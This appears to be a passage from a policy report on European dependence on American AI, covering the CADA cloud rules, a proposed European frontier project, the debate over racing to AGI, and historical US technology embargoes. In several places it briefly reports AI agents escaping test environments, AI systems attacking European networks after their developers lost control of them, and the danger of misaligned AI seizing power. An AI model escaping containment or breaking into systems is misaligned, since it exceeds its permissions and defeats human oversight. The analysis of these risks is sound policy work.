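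The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents American businesses, argues that Europe wants its companies to be trusted with sensitive work in the US but does not extend the same trust to American companies. *Sovereignty Shouldn't Mean Exclusion* (Heiber, 2026) lists European companies that do such work for the US government. The American subsidiary of Italy's Leonardo is the only developer of some important components for the US Navy's ballistic missile submarines, and France's Thales supplies parts for American passports. Heiber argues from these examples that Europe can trust American companies with its data.

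The comparison has a weakness, since the United States usually makes foreign-owned defence contractors shield sensitive work from their foreign parents, much as CADA's level 2 would require of cloud companies. Heiber has a better case against level 3, which would exclude most foreign-controlled companies however well they shielded their work. Propp notes that foreign companies can qualify for the highest level of the equivalent American scheme for government cloud services. He adds that several European governments can also demand data held abroad, and that OVHcloud complies with the CLOUD Act.

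American pressure on CADA has mostly been quiet. Cloud companies took their concerns to the Commerce Department, which began talking to European officials. Technology associations from the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia also asked EU governments to change the proposal. In June Propp thought CADA might avoid becoming another trade dispute. A month later Trump announced his Section 301 investigation, whose immediate cause was the fine on Google. The think tank ITIF praised the investigation in *Trump Admin Is Right to Use Section 301* (2026). The administration has not publicly retaliated against CADA itself, and it may wait to see what the Parliament and the Council adopt.

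### European developers and Chinese substitutes

Mistral remains Europe's best hope for a general-purpose model, but in *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) judges that neither Mistral nor its peers have come close to the frontier, and that the best researchers no longer believe in these companies. Leicht is a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who writes about middle powers (economies that matter in AI but have no frontier developer). Germany's Aleph Alpha has merged with Cohere, a Canadian developer that is also below the frontier by Schwab and colleagues' measure of training compute.

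European companies do better with specialised products. ElevenLabs makes synthetic voices and Black Forest Labs generates images. Lovable, a Swedish company whose product builds software from written instructions, is also successful but relies on American frontier models. Losing access to these models would therefore damage one of Europe's leading AI companies along with its customers.

For many businesses, Chinese models are the most practical substitute for American ones. Shamir reports that companies often choose Chinese models over the best American ones because they are cheaper and can do the particular job the company needs. A European company can also keep its own copy of any model with published weights, so neither the US nor the Chinese government can switch it off.

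Open Chinese models are weaker substitutes for American ones where capability matters most, as Kimi K3's poor result in the July 2026 network test suggests. A hospital could use one to summarise records, but it would be a poor replacement for an American model that looks for flaws in the hospital's network. Chinese developers could also stop publishing their models' weights. European companies would keep the copies they had, but these would gradually become obsolete. The companies would also have to check the copies for hidden flaws and find enough chips to run them.

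### Leicht's case against half-measures

*The Moonshot* estimates that a serious attempt to reach the frontier would cost about $500 billion over four years. About $275 to $300 billion would buy roughly 3 million advanced chips and the data centres for them, which would need 5 to 6 gigawatts of power. Another $25 billion would buy the best parts of existing companies such as Mistral. The project would need fewer chips to serve customers than an American developer, because it would have few customers at first. Leicht says his chip figures could be far off, though probably not by a factor of ten.

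All five planned gigafactories would have about 500,000 chips, a sixth of what Leicht thinks necessary. Europe could afford his budget of $125 billion a year, which is around 0.6 per cent of the EU's GDP, but the money would not guarantee success. Meta plans to spend the same amount on capital projects in 2026, and Shamir notes that its models still don't match those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Leicht calls anything less "sovereignty theatre". Schwab and colleagues summarise his wider criticism as a warning that the drive for sovereignty can leave countries on a "permanent periphery". A government that pushes its businesses towards weaker domestic models slows their growth without gaining a frontier developer. If this reduced Europe's growth from 3 to 2 per cent a year, its economy would be about 9 per cent smaller after ten years, leaving less money for the next attempt. Leicht argues for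 importing frontier AI in another essay on his blog, *Threading the Needle*.

Leicht himself emphasises that depending on American AI is risky. In the interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, he says that countries without frontier models will by default bear all the risks of AI and receive few of the benefits. He prefers buying American AI while Europe can still negotiate reliable access, but thinks a full-scale project could become necessary if the United States grows more unpredictable.

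The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, calls Leicht's essay the best on the subject but worries that its price tag could become an excuse for doing nothing. Whether a cheaper project is worthwhile depends mostly on how useful a second-best model is. If a year-old model can do most office work, Europe can reduce the harm from a cut-off for far less than $500 billion. But if only the newest models can defend a network or speed up research, a cheap alternative will fail when Europe needs it. Today's evidence supports a cheaper fallback for ordinary business and Leicht's view for cyber defence. As AI improves, more work may become like cyber defence, where rivals with better models set the standard.

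### Would hosting American data centres protect access?

Shamir suggests that Europe could gain influence by hosting computers for American AI developers, which are short of compute. In March 2026, for example, Anthropic reduced how much paying customers could use its models at peak hours. A developer with many of its servers in Europe would have more to lose from a transatlantic dispute and more reason to lobby against restrictions. In *AI Preparedness*, the think tank CFG recommends special compute zones with faster permits, which could attract private investment without large public spending.

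The June order shows the limits of this idea. It bound Anthropic as an American company, so Anthropic would have had to obey even if all its servers had been in Spain. A reader commenting on Shamir's article objected that corporate compliance "travels with the company regardless of where the racks sit". European data centres could not have influenced the decision either, because American officials, according to Leicht, did not seriously consider its effects on allies.

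A developer that had to cut off Europeans could still use its chips in Europe for Americans, because a data centre in Spain can serve users in Texas. To put pressure on the developer, Spain would have to shut the data centre down or threaten to. That would work much faster than withholding ASML's machines, but it would make other companies hesitate to build in Europe. The EU's share of the world's compute is also too small for the American industry to be crippled by losing it.

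Who owns the chips may matter more than where they are. A European company that rents its chips to an American developer could use them to run an open model after a cut-off, whereas a European government would first have to seize any chips the developer owned. Hosting data centres therefore does little to protect Europe's access to the best models, but European ownership of them could make losing that access less damaging.

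### Specialising and pooling resources

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* sets out four strategies: specialise in part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several countries. Snabe's blueprint mostly follows the first. It concentrates on health, transport, food and farming, defence and space, advanced manufacturing, and robotics, where European companies have expertise and data that American developers lack.

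Industrial AI costs less to develop than a frontier model and could make foreign customers depend on Europe. But many specialised products run on someone else's general-purpose model, as Lovable's does. A German robot maker might have the best factory data in the world and still need an American model to plan the robot's work. Specialising would then raise Europe's income without removing the risk of being cut off from American models. General-purpose models could also improve enough to replace specialised products, as they have already done with some translation software.

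Other countries could share the cost of a frontier project. Leicht would start with the EU, Canada and Australia, because Britain, Japan and South Korea rely too heavily on American security guarantees to be dependable members. Governments would jointly own the resulting company, following the example of Airbus. CFG proposes a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, in which member countries would together govern a centre with enough compute to train frontier models.

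Joint purchasing would be easier. Brookings recommends that governments sign binding agreements to buy AI from one another's companies, which would give those companies reliable revenue and data from real use. Promised contracts from Canada and Japan could help Mistral raise money that the French government alone could not provide, but Mistral would still have far less compute than it needs to catch up.

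Any coalition is vulnerable because its members can leave. France left the Eurofighter project, which Shamir cites as a model for sharing costs between European governments, in 1985 to build its own combat aircraft. The United States could encourage a member to leave an AI coalition by offering it new data centres and an exemption from export controls. Leicht therefore wants members to irrevocably commit most of their money and computers at the start. Governments would have to do this before they knew whether the project would work, and while each could still hope for a better deal from Washington.

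## Disagreement over how fast to build AGI

Europe would need years to build a frontier developer of its own, so it would benefit more than the United States from a slower race. In September 2026 Ursula von der Leyen called for the leading developers to slow down for safety reasons. Six days later Trump told the United Nations that the United States rejected international control of AI. Each side favours the speed that serves its interests, but either could still be right about the danger.

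### Why the leader and the follower want different speeds

Suppose, with invented numbers, that getting AGI a year sooner is worth 30 to the United States, whose companies would earn most of the profits, and 10 to Europe. Suppose also that rushing adds 2 percentage points to the chance of an accident in which each side would lose 1,000, so each has an expected loss of 20. On balance, the United States would gain 10 from rushing and Europe would lose 10, even though they agree completely about the technology and its risks.

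Fear of China can widen this disagreement or resolve it. If the United States believes that hurrying also prevents a Chinese lead, and values that at 15, its gain from hurrying rises from 10 to 25. But Europe doesn't want China to dominate AI either. If it also values preventing a Chinese lead at 15, its loss of 10 from hurrying becomes a gain of 5, and it should support the American position.

A larger risk would also lead the two sides to agree. If rushing added 5 percentage points to the chance of an accident, each would expect to lose 50, and both would be better off waiting. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how dangerous rushing is and how likely China is to win if the United States slows down, neither of which anyone can measure well.

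### Von der Leyen's call to "pace the frontier"

Von der Leyen made her proposal on 16 September in her annual address to the European Parliament. She warned about hacking and self-improving models, and mentioned AI agents that had escaped from their test environments. She argued that "if the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too" (quoted in Soares and Jahangir, 2026, *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means*).

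She was referring to American executives. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published an essay asking rival laboratories to improve their models more slowly. According to *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown* (Stanciuc, 2026), he also wanted outside evaluators to work inside the laboratories and an exemption from American antitrust law so that competitors could coordinate. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him the same day. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed three days later, arguing that competition already gives laboratories a reason to build safely.

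Von der Leyen's speech contained less than the headlines suggested. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) lists two safety measures. The EU would bring the main frontier laboratories together to discuss how it could support their efforts, and it would keep working with like-minded partners on model testing, verification and early warning. Neither measure limits what a company may train or release. She gave no date for the meeting and did not name the companies she would invite.

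The proposal drew several criticisms. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute disliked hearing Amodei's language "copied almost wholesale". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, welcomed von der Leyen's directness but wanted clear red lines and an answer to what Europe would do if nobody could show that a system remained under human control. Some members of the European Parliament were sceptical because most leading developers are outside Europe, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026).

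The Commission could, however, help the laboratories by explaining in advance what kind of safety agreement it would accept under EU competition law, which it enforces. That law prohibits agreements between companies that limit technical development, as an agreement to slow down would. An American antitrust exemption would not protect OpenAI and Anthropic from a European case. The Commission could provide this guidance at almost no cost and without Trump's approval.

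### Canada's Technology Stability Board

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a more permanent forum. He attended von der Leyen's speech, in which she suggested making Canada an "associate member" of the EU, and said that month that a global technology body similar to the Financial Stability Board would make sense. The G20 created that board in 2009, after the financial crisis, and Carney once chaired it. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators to agree on standards and review one another's progress, but it cannot force a country to comply.

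The Canadian version might do more. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said the board would evaluate models before their release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The Financial Stability Board doesn't evaluate banks' new products before their release. The new board would need the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased American model, and probably the US government's too. The Commerce Department could treat a Canadian or German evaluator's access as an export, as it did with Anthropic's foreign users in June.

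In a joint statement at the UN on 22 September, 20 countries, including Canada, Germany, Ireland, Finland and Norway, called on governments to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) reports that on the same day Trump denounced attempts to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI.

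The American midterm elections in November encouraged the EU to try again. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres. According to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk, Brussels hoped a weakened Trump would make a global pact more likely. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital commissioner, said the EU was pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Von der Leyen saw an opportunity to work with Congress, although she expected it to take time.

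Congress can pass safety laws, hold hearings and attach conditions to spending, but the Constitution does not let it negotiate a treaty, and Trump can veto its bills until January 2029. If the forecasters who expect AGI in 2027 or 2028 are right, a treaty that waits for the next president will come too late. An American safety law with enough support from both parties is a more realistic goal, and the EU could match it without a formal agreement.

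Canada also wants a global technology stability board soon. *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that the minister, Solomon, said on 3 December that something needed to be set up very quickly. Canada and the EU could start a board without the United States. It could share incident reports and test models already on sale, but it would not have access to the most capable systems.

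### The American position and the White House Accord

The American government's official position is that it is in an AI race it has to win. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". The plan therefore includes Europe among the intended winners, but it predates the order that cut allies off from Anthropic's models.

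The administration has endorsed safeguards for AI. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general). The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and mentions possible future "laws or regulations" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

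Trump called the accord "morally binding", meaning a company can break it without a legal penalty. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". Under the accord, companies are expected to check their work, but it contains nothing about slowing that work down.

American and European safety measures now overlap considerably:

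| Measure | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Controls inside companies | The AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks | The accord calls for internal controls and independent oversight by company boards |
| Outside checks | The Code of Practice normally calls for outside evaluators, and the AI Office can demand access to a model | The accord calls for outside evaluators, and the government invites developers to show it new models first |
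| Serious incidents | Developers must report them to the AI Office | California requires developers to report them |
| Penalties | Fines of up to 3% of turnover, or removal from the market | None under the accord, although officials used export controls against Anthropic |

A developer could use much of the same testing for both systems, which supports Virkkunen's claim that the two sides differ less in practice than in their speeches. They still differ over who has final authority. The accord relies on companies to police themselves, whereas the AI Office can appoint its own experts and impose penalties. Basu mentions a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety concerns raised inside the company months before its models broke into other organisations' systems. Outside evaluators without the power to overrule those leaders might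 have struggled to stop them.

### The argument for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the case for racing in detail before they reject it. By racing they mean that a government bases its AI policy mainly on getting AGI before anyone else. It avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its rivals. The case has four premises:

1. Developers can build AGI soon.
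2. A country that controls AGI while its rivals don't will have a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate all of them.
3. A country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
4. At least one other country is already racing or will probably start.

Supporters add that AI could cure diseases and raise incomes, so slower development would delay those benefits. They also argue that speed can help safety, because researchers learn most from studying powerful models and can use those models as assistants. Finally, AI that speeds up AI research might turn a small lead into a very large one.

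Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the argument as a prisoner's dilemma. The table applies their numbers to the United States and China, with the American result first. Only the ranking of the numbers matters.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **The United States races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. The United States should therefore race whatever China does, and the same reasoning applies to China. Both end up with 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

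### Objections to racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that this table leaves out much of the danger. AI systems with the wrong goals could seize power, people could misuse obedient ones, and a country could start a war to stop a rival from getting AGI. A series of disruptions could overwhelm society, or people could gradually hand control to machines because their competitors were doing so. Better technical methods for making AI obedient would mainly reduce the danger from wrong goals. Preventing a war, for example, requires diplomacy, and training larger models does not make diplomacy faster.

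Racing also leaves less time for technical safety research. If developers move twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. It also makes safety tests less useful, because a company that is afraid to stop gains little from learning that its model is dangerous.

For these reasons, the paper lowers the payoff from 2 to 1 when both countries race. Racing is still the better choice for each country, because it yields 1 rather than 0 if the other races, and 4 rather than 3 if the other holds back. Opponents of racing therefore also need to show that winning is worth less than supporters of racing think, or that holding back makes the other side less likely to race.

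The paper gives several reasons to doubt that winning would be decisive. AI may improve in small steps, so a country a few steps behind could still defend itself. Spies may steal the leader's model, since AI companies' security cannot stop a determined foreign state. A rival that expects to lose might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres before they give the leader an advantage.

Suppose these problems reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to 2. If China holds back, the United States now gets 3 by also holding back and only 2 by racing. If China races, the United States should still race. With these illustrative numbers, holding back is better if the chance that China races is below 50 per cent. The decision then depends on the fourth premise.

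*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that American policy could provoke it into doing so. The paper identifies three dangers for the United States: a rival could overtake it, the race could start a war, and everyone could lose control of AI. War is more likely partly because AI is harder to count than missiles or aircraft. Each side could overestimate its strength and expect to win, or attack early because it feared it was about to fall behind.

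Some of this is disputed. The political scientist James Fearon, whom the paper cites, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, which would make a surprise attack less tempting. The claim about China is difficult to check from outside. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether a country should race if it is certain that its opponent will. They argue convincingly against racing as a first choice, but their argument offers little help to an American president whose intelligence agencies report a large secret Chinese project.

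Both papers concentrate on great powers that can choose whether to race, which Europe, for now, cannot do. If the United States and China both race, Europe shares the danger of an accident or a war without having a real chance of winning. If the United States wins, Europe depends on American goodwill. If the United States holds back and China doesn't, Europe may depend on China. Europe therefore has the most to gain from restraint by both powers and should be wary of restraint by the United States alone. Soares and Jahangir describe von der Leyen's planned meeting as one for leading American laboratories, so on its own it would not secure restraint by China.

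### Does Europe want a slowdown because it is behind?

An American official could reasonably be suspicious. In the same speech, von der Leyen said Europe did not need to develop frontier technology to get the most value from it, but a year earlier she had called European AI essential to the continent's independence. The Commission's July 2026 plan still calls for sovereign frontier models, and the EU wants to triple its data-centre capacity. If American developers stopped improving their models for a year while Mistral continued, Mistral might close its estimated gap with them of 6 to 12 months, provided it could find enough computing power.

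The timing suggests that Europe wants a slowdown for some reason other than being behind in AI. It was also far behind in 2025, but that year the Commission proposed postponing parts of the AI Act and promised large investments in AI instead of asking for a slowdown. By September 2026, American AI agents had broken out of test environments, and several of the executives responsible for such systems had asked for a slower pace. Countries with different positions in AI, such as Norway, South Africa and Turkey, also signed the UN statement.

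Europeans were also affected. The open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises says that AI systems attacked European computer networks after developers lost control of them. The Commission is still gathering details from the developers, so the extent of the damage is not publicly known. But even a few such cases give Europe a legitimate interest in how American laboratories work.

The June cut-off complicates matters because it happened in the same period and gave Europe a second reason to welcome a delay, by making dependence on American AI look more dangerous. Most plausibly, the incidents prompted von der Leyen's call, and being behind made it less risky. Europe has no leading developer that would lose money or move abroad, so she risked much less than an American president would by saying the same thing.

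A European effort to catch up can be consistent with slowing the frontier. A European project that reproduces what American companies can already do adds a supplier without creating new capabilities. However, it is also another organisation that could have an accident or have its model stolen, and if it reached the frontier, it would have the same reasons to race as everyone else. Europe could make its position more credible by promising now that its own developers would follow any limit it asks Americans to accept. The AI Act already treats Mistral and OpenAI alike, but Europe has made no such promise about the pace of development.

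### What each side would have to verify

The United States would mainly need to know that China was slowing down too. Inspectors can look for large data centres by their electricity use and cooling equipment, and chip records show roughly how much computing power a country has. It is much harder to tell what the chips are being used for, because a data centre that serves customers by day could train a model at night.

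Even an effective limit on computing power would gradually weaken. If a treaty capped the computing power for a single training run, and developers learned to get twice as much out of it every year, then after three years the cap would allow a model that once required eight times as much. The parties would have to lower the cap regularly or limit what models can do, but Rendall and colleagues note that the methods for measuring capabilities are often imprecise.

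American companies would also have to trust one another. If Anthropic slows down and Meta does not, Anthropic loses customers and the world gets the same model a few months later. Amodei's proposal for evaluators inside the laboratories is meant to solve this. Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos in November, two months after his essay, which suggests that it is hard for one company to slow down alone.

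Europe's main concern would be models that developers keep for themselves. A company could appear to respect an agreement by delaying its public releases, while using a more powerful model internally to speed up its research. European officials would need evidence about training runs and internal use as well as products, and most of that evidence is in the United States.

The United States and the EU could start by exchanging information that reveals few secrets. Companies might report the total computing power used in each large training run, and an American evaluator could confirm the figure to the EU's AI Office. In return, the United States could ask for the same information about the EU's gigafactories, to check that Europe wasn't using a pause to catch up. This exchange would test whether they could trust each other with more sensitive evidence, but it would give the United States no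 assurance about China.

### If one American company built AGI first

A sudden breakthrough at one American company would strain the alliance most. If several companies reached AGI at about the same time, Europeans could choose between them, and no single failure or decision would matter as much. With only one supplier, the US government could control the whole world's access with one letter, as it did with Anthropic's two models in June.

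The United States and Europe would also have their strongest reasons to disagree about speed. American officials might want the company to use its lead as quickly as possible, before China stole the model or built its own. Europeans would want to know whether the model was safe, who controlled it and what the company was doing with it. The more decisive the Americans thought their lead was, the less willing they would be to let foreign evaluators investigate these questions.

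If China or Russia thought the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage from AGI, it might sabotage the developer's data centres or threaten war. European members of NATO could be drawn into that conflict because of a decision they had no part in, and some of the data centres might be in their countries.

There would be little time to settle any of this. AI that speeds up its own development could widen the company's lead within months, while the EU, under its procedure for responding to economic coercion, could take more than six months to decide whether coercion had occurred. The company might also keep the breakthrough secret at first, which could delay Europe's response.

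A breakthrough need not divide the allies permanently. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider it possible that progress will be gradual, in which case competitors would follow within months and European customers would have a choice again. The United States could also offer its allies early access for defence and medicine. Such terms would be easier to agree on before any company has AGI, because nobody would yet know which company will succeed, how large its lead will be, or exactly how much Washington is being asked to share.

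## Earlier American restrictions on allies' access to technology

The United States has withheld important technology from its European allies several times since the Second World War, and the Europeans usually tried to build their own. Britain built an atomic bomb and Europe built a very successful rocket, but France failed to create a computer industry that could compete with IBM. The successful projects took about six years or more. In 1982, by contrast, European governments refused to obey an American restriction, and Ronald Reagan lifted it within five months.

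### The McMahon Act and the British bomb

British scientists helped build the first atomic bombs in the United States, and in 1944 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill secretly agreed to continue this cooperation after the war. Most members of Congress knew nothing about the agreement when they passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, usually called the McMahon Act. It prohibited American officials from sharing information about nuclear weapons with any other country. Congress wanted to preserve the American monopoly, and news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that year had made sharing secrets look dangerous.

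The British government decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in October 1952. Atomic Archive's *Britain Goes Nuclear* puts the yield at about 25 kilotons. The project used roughly 11 per cent of the Ministry of Supply's budget between 1946 and 1952, according to the UK Defence Journal. Several of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, so they did not start from nothing. Even so, Britain remained behind the United States, which tested a hydrogen device four weeks after the first British test. Britain needed another five years to match that.

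The cut-off was less complete than the law implied. Automatic Ballpoint's *Underground Testing* (2010), a blog essay on the period, argues that cooperation continued quietly throughout. President Eisenhower thought the Act had been a mistake. British officials told the historian John Baylis that many American scientists, intelligence officials and politicians agreed with him and worked with the British to change it.

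Congress amended the Act in 1958, and the two governments signed a Mutual Defence Agreement that July. The amendment let the United States share weapon designs only with allies that had already made substantial progress themselves, which then meant Britain. Building its own bombs therefore helped Britain regain access to American ones, although the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 had also made the United States keener on allied help. The UK government still calls the agreement the cornerstone of nuclear cooperation with the United States. The agreement also made Britain more dependent on the United States, and within five years Britain had given up developing its own long-range missile and arranged to buy American ones for its submarines.

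### Computers for the French bomb

France tested its first atomic bomb in 1960 and intended to keep its nuclear forces outside NATO's control. American officials feared that this would encourage other countries to build nuclear weapons. In April 1964 the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* barred agencies from giving any help that would significantly affect the timing, quality or cost of the French programme.

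American officials did not try to block everything France wanted. In *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant*, Dean Rusk discussed a French request for 63 kilograms of uranium-235 and two proposed computer sales. He supported supplying the uranium because the United States had promised it in a 1959 agreement and refusing would look like breaking that commitment. No agreement covered the computers, so his main question was whether blocking the sales would slow France enough to justify interfering with trade, and he had not yet decided. The government later refused licences for the most powerful machines, including Control Data's 6600, then the fastest computer in the world.

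France tested a hydrogen bomb in August 1968 despite the restriction, which still lasted well into the 1970s. By then, American officials no longer agreed on its purpose. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt described the confusion in 1975 in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger had told the French that he would sympathetically consider a request for a newer computer, the CDC 7600. The French ordered it, but licensing officials balked because their only written guidance still prohibited such sales. IBM then complained that the government had repeatedly told it not to sell the French similar computers.

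In 1975 Kissinger rejected a proposal to ask the president for an exception, but the next year he recommended one himself. In the *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*, he argued that a refusal might slow the French programme somewhat but would not stop it. He also wanted to tell the French president about the approval in person, hoping that France would then support stricter rules on nuclear exports. Ford did not mark a decision on the memorandum. By then the United States was secretly helping France with its missiles, and the French said this saved them "time and money", according to the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*.

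The French government responded publicly to its dependence with Plan Calcul, a programme it launched in 1966 to create a national computer industry. The refused licences were one reason for the programme. Another was that the American company General Electric had bought control of Machines Bull, France's main computer maker, in 1964. The government merged two smaller French companies into a new one, CII, which it wanted to become a business that could survive without state support.

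The archival study *Plan Calcul* (2022) finds that the French state ended up as the programme's funder, entrepreneur and customer. CII's first large computer was an American design made under licence. In 1973 CII joined Siemens of Germany and Philips of the Netherlands in a European alliance called Unidata, but in 1975 a new French government pulled out and merged CII with a partly American company. That same year, French weapons designers were trying to buy an American computer, the CDC 7600.

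American officials did consider helping Europe to catch up. Papers in the State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues* show that in June 1966 President Johnson's science adviser, Donald Hornig, proposed a NATO computer centre with the most advanced American and European machines. A day earlier, George Ball, the State Department's second-ranking official, had blamed Europe's weakness on companies that were too small and spent too little on research, and had written that America should not give its technological lead away "for nothing". NATO was still discussing the centre as Johnson's presidency was ending.

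### Symphonie and Ariane

In 1967 France and West Germany agreed to build two experimental communications satellites, called Symphonie, but they had no reliable rocket to launch them. Europe's joint rocket, Europa, which had a British first stage, a French second stage and a German third stage, kept failing. The obvious alternative was to pay NASA to launch the satellites.

From 1965, American policy was not to help other countries build communications satellites that might compete with Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. Comsat, an American company, initially held 61 per cent of Intelsat and the European members together held 30 per cent, so Comsat could block any decision. In October 1968 NASA offered to launch France and Germany's Symphonie satellites for a fee if the two countries accepted that the satellites were experimental. The Europeans took this to mean that they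 could test the satellites but not use them commercially.

The terms then changed during negotiations. In October 1970 an American official wrote that the United States would launch a European satellite system unless Intelsat voted against it. The Europeans took this to mean that two thirds of the members would have to object. In February 1971 he wrote that two thirds would have to vote in favour. With 77 members, the number of votes Europe needed rose from 26 to 52. Comsat and the American aerospace industry had lobbied for the stricter requirement, while the acting head of NASA feared that it would destroy the chance of European help with the Space Shuttle.

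The Europa rocket failed again in November 1971, and the Europeans cancelled it in 1973. France and Germany had to accept the American conditions, and the two Symphonie satellites went into orbit in December 1974 and August 1975. According to Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications*, the programme's managers considered the ban on commercial use plain protectionism. Airbus is hardly a neutral source, since it grew out of the companies that built Symphonie, but American officials' papers also show that they wanted to protect Intelsat from competitors.

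In July 1973, before Symphonie flew, European ministers agreed to build a new rocket, Ariane. Hubert Curien, who later led the French and European space agencies, said Symphonie had helped cause the decision. André Lebeau, another former head of the French agency, argued that Ariane would never have won approval if the Americans had sold the two launches without special conditions. The conditions probably mattered most because they gave an argument to French officials who already wanted a rocket. Britain had long preferred to buy cheaper American launches, and West Germany lost interest after Europa's failure. Both countries agreed to Ariane as part of a bargain that also funded a maritime satellite for Britain and a German-led laboratory for the Space Shuttle.

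France made the bargain possible by offering to pay most of the cost and cover the development risks. It asked its partners to pay 40 per cent, according to ESA's *Thirty-five years of Ariane* (2014). Europe's chief negotiator had estimated in 1970 that developing a launcher would cost roughly $1 billion. Ariane first flew on 24 December 1979, almost six and a half years after the ministers' decision.

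### Why Ariane sold and French computers did not

Ariane's engineers avoided new technology because they wanted a simple, reliable rocket, and they reused what France had learned from its earlier Diamant rocket. This was good enough because a satellite owner mainly needs the satellite to reach the right orbit at an acceptable price. Owners also choose a rocket separately for each satellite, so Arianespace, the company that sold the launches, could win customers one at a time.

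CII had a much harder market. In 1964, IBM had introduced the System/360, a family of computers that could all run the same programs. A bank with software written for IBM would have had to rewrite much of it to use a French machine. IBM also earned enough from worldwide sales to keep improving its computers, while CII sold mostly to the French state. CII's European partnership came seven years after Plan Calcul began and lasted only two years.

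American mistakes also helped Ariane. The US government planned to launch almost everything on the Space Shuttle and let production of its older rockets run down. The Shuttle was about two years late, which gave Ariane a chance to win early contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ambitious New Programs Planned*. In 1985 an average launch cost $24 million on Ariane and $18 million on the Shuttle, but NASA officials expected to raise the Shuttle's price by 60 to 80 per cent, to between $29 million and $32 million. Arianespace's first fully commercial mission, in May 1984, carried an American satellite, according to Via Satellite.

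The United States stopped using the Shuttle to launch commercial satellites soon after Challenger exploded in January 1986. Ten years later Arianespace had about half of a $3 billion world market, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Ariane Explosion Blows Up More Than a New Rocket*. ESA's *The Ariane 'success' story* (2010) says that American decisions created an opening, but that Ariane still had to prove itself reliable.

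Ariane's commercial lead did not last. SpaceX, an American company, took much of the market in the 2010s. It charged almost half as much, according to HEC Stories' *Ariane*. Ariane's earlier rival had stopped improving for a time, but Ariane struggled when a new one began to improve quickly. Europe still kept its own access to space, which was France's original aim.

### The Siberian gas pipeline

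In the early 1980s several western European countries agreed to finance and equip a pipeline of about 4,500 kilometres from Siberia in return for Soviet gas. The Reagan administration thought the gas would make western Europe dependent on Moscow and the sales would pay for Soviet weapons. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, Reagan barred American companies from supplying equipment for the pipeline. The ban also affected British, West German and Italian companies that were building the pipeline's turbines around rotors from General Electric.

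On 18 June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that made American designs under licence. The extended ban applied even to contracts they had already signed. Like today's foreign direct product rule, it relied on the American origin of the technology to control what Europeans made in Europe.

European governments told their companies to deliver. France requisitioned compressors from Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texan company, and the first left by ship in late August. Margaret Thatcher, usually one of Reagan's closest allies, objected to his interference with existing contracts, and her government used a 1980 law to forbid four companies in Britain from obeying him. Italy and West Germany also supported their manufacturers. In response, the Commerce Department cut off access to American technology for the companies that delivered,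 and later limited this penalty to oil and gas equipment.

Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November. He presented this as part of an agreement with the allies to study stricter limits on trade with the Soviet Union, but France denied having joined any such agreement. Gas deliveries began in 1984.

The US government retreated mainly because the European companies already had what they needed to start delivering. General Electric had shipped about 20 rotors before the ban, and the French company Alsthom had a licence to make more. To stop the deliveries, the US government would have had to punish more and more companies in allied countries during a recession. It also needed those allies to accept new American nuclear missiles in 1983.

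The policy was also hard to defend at home, because American farmers were still selling grain to the Soviet Union while manufacturers were losing orders. Caterpillar, for example, lost a $90 million sale of pipe-laying machines, and the Soviet Union turned to Komatsu of Japan. This case fits poorly with Drezner's argument that allies concede more than rivals do. But the Europeans had more to lose than usual, since complying would have meant giving up both the contracts and the gas.

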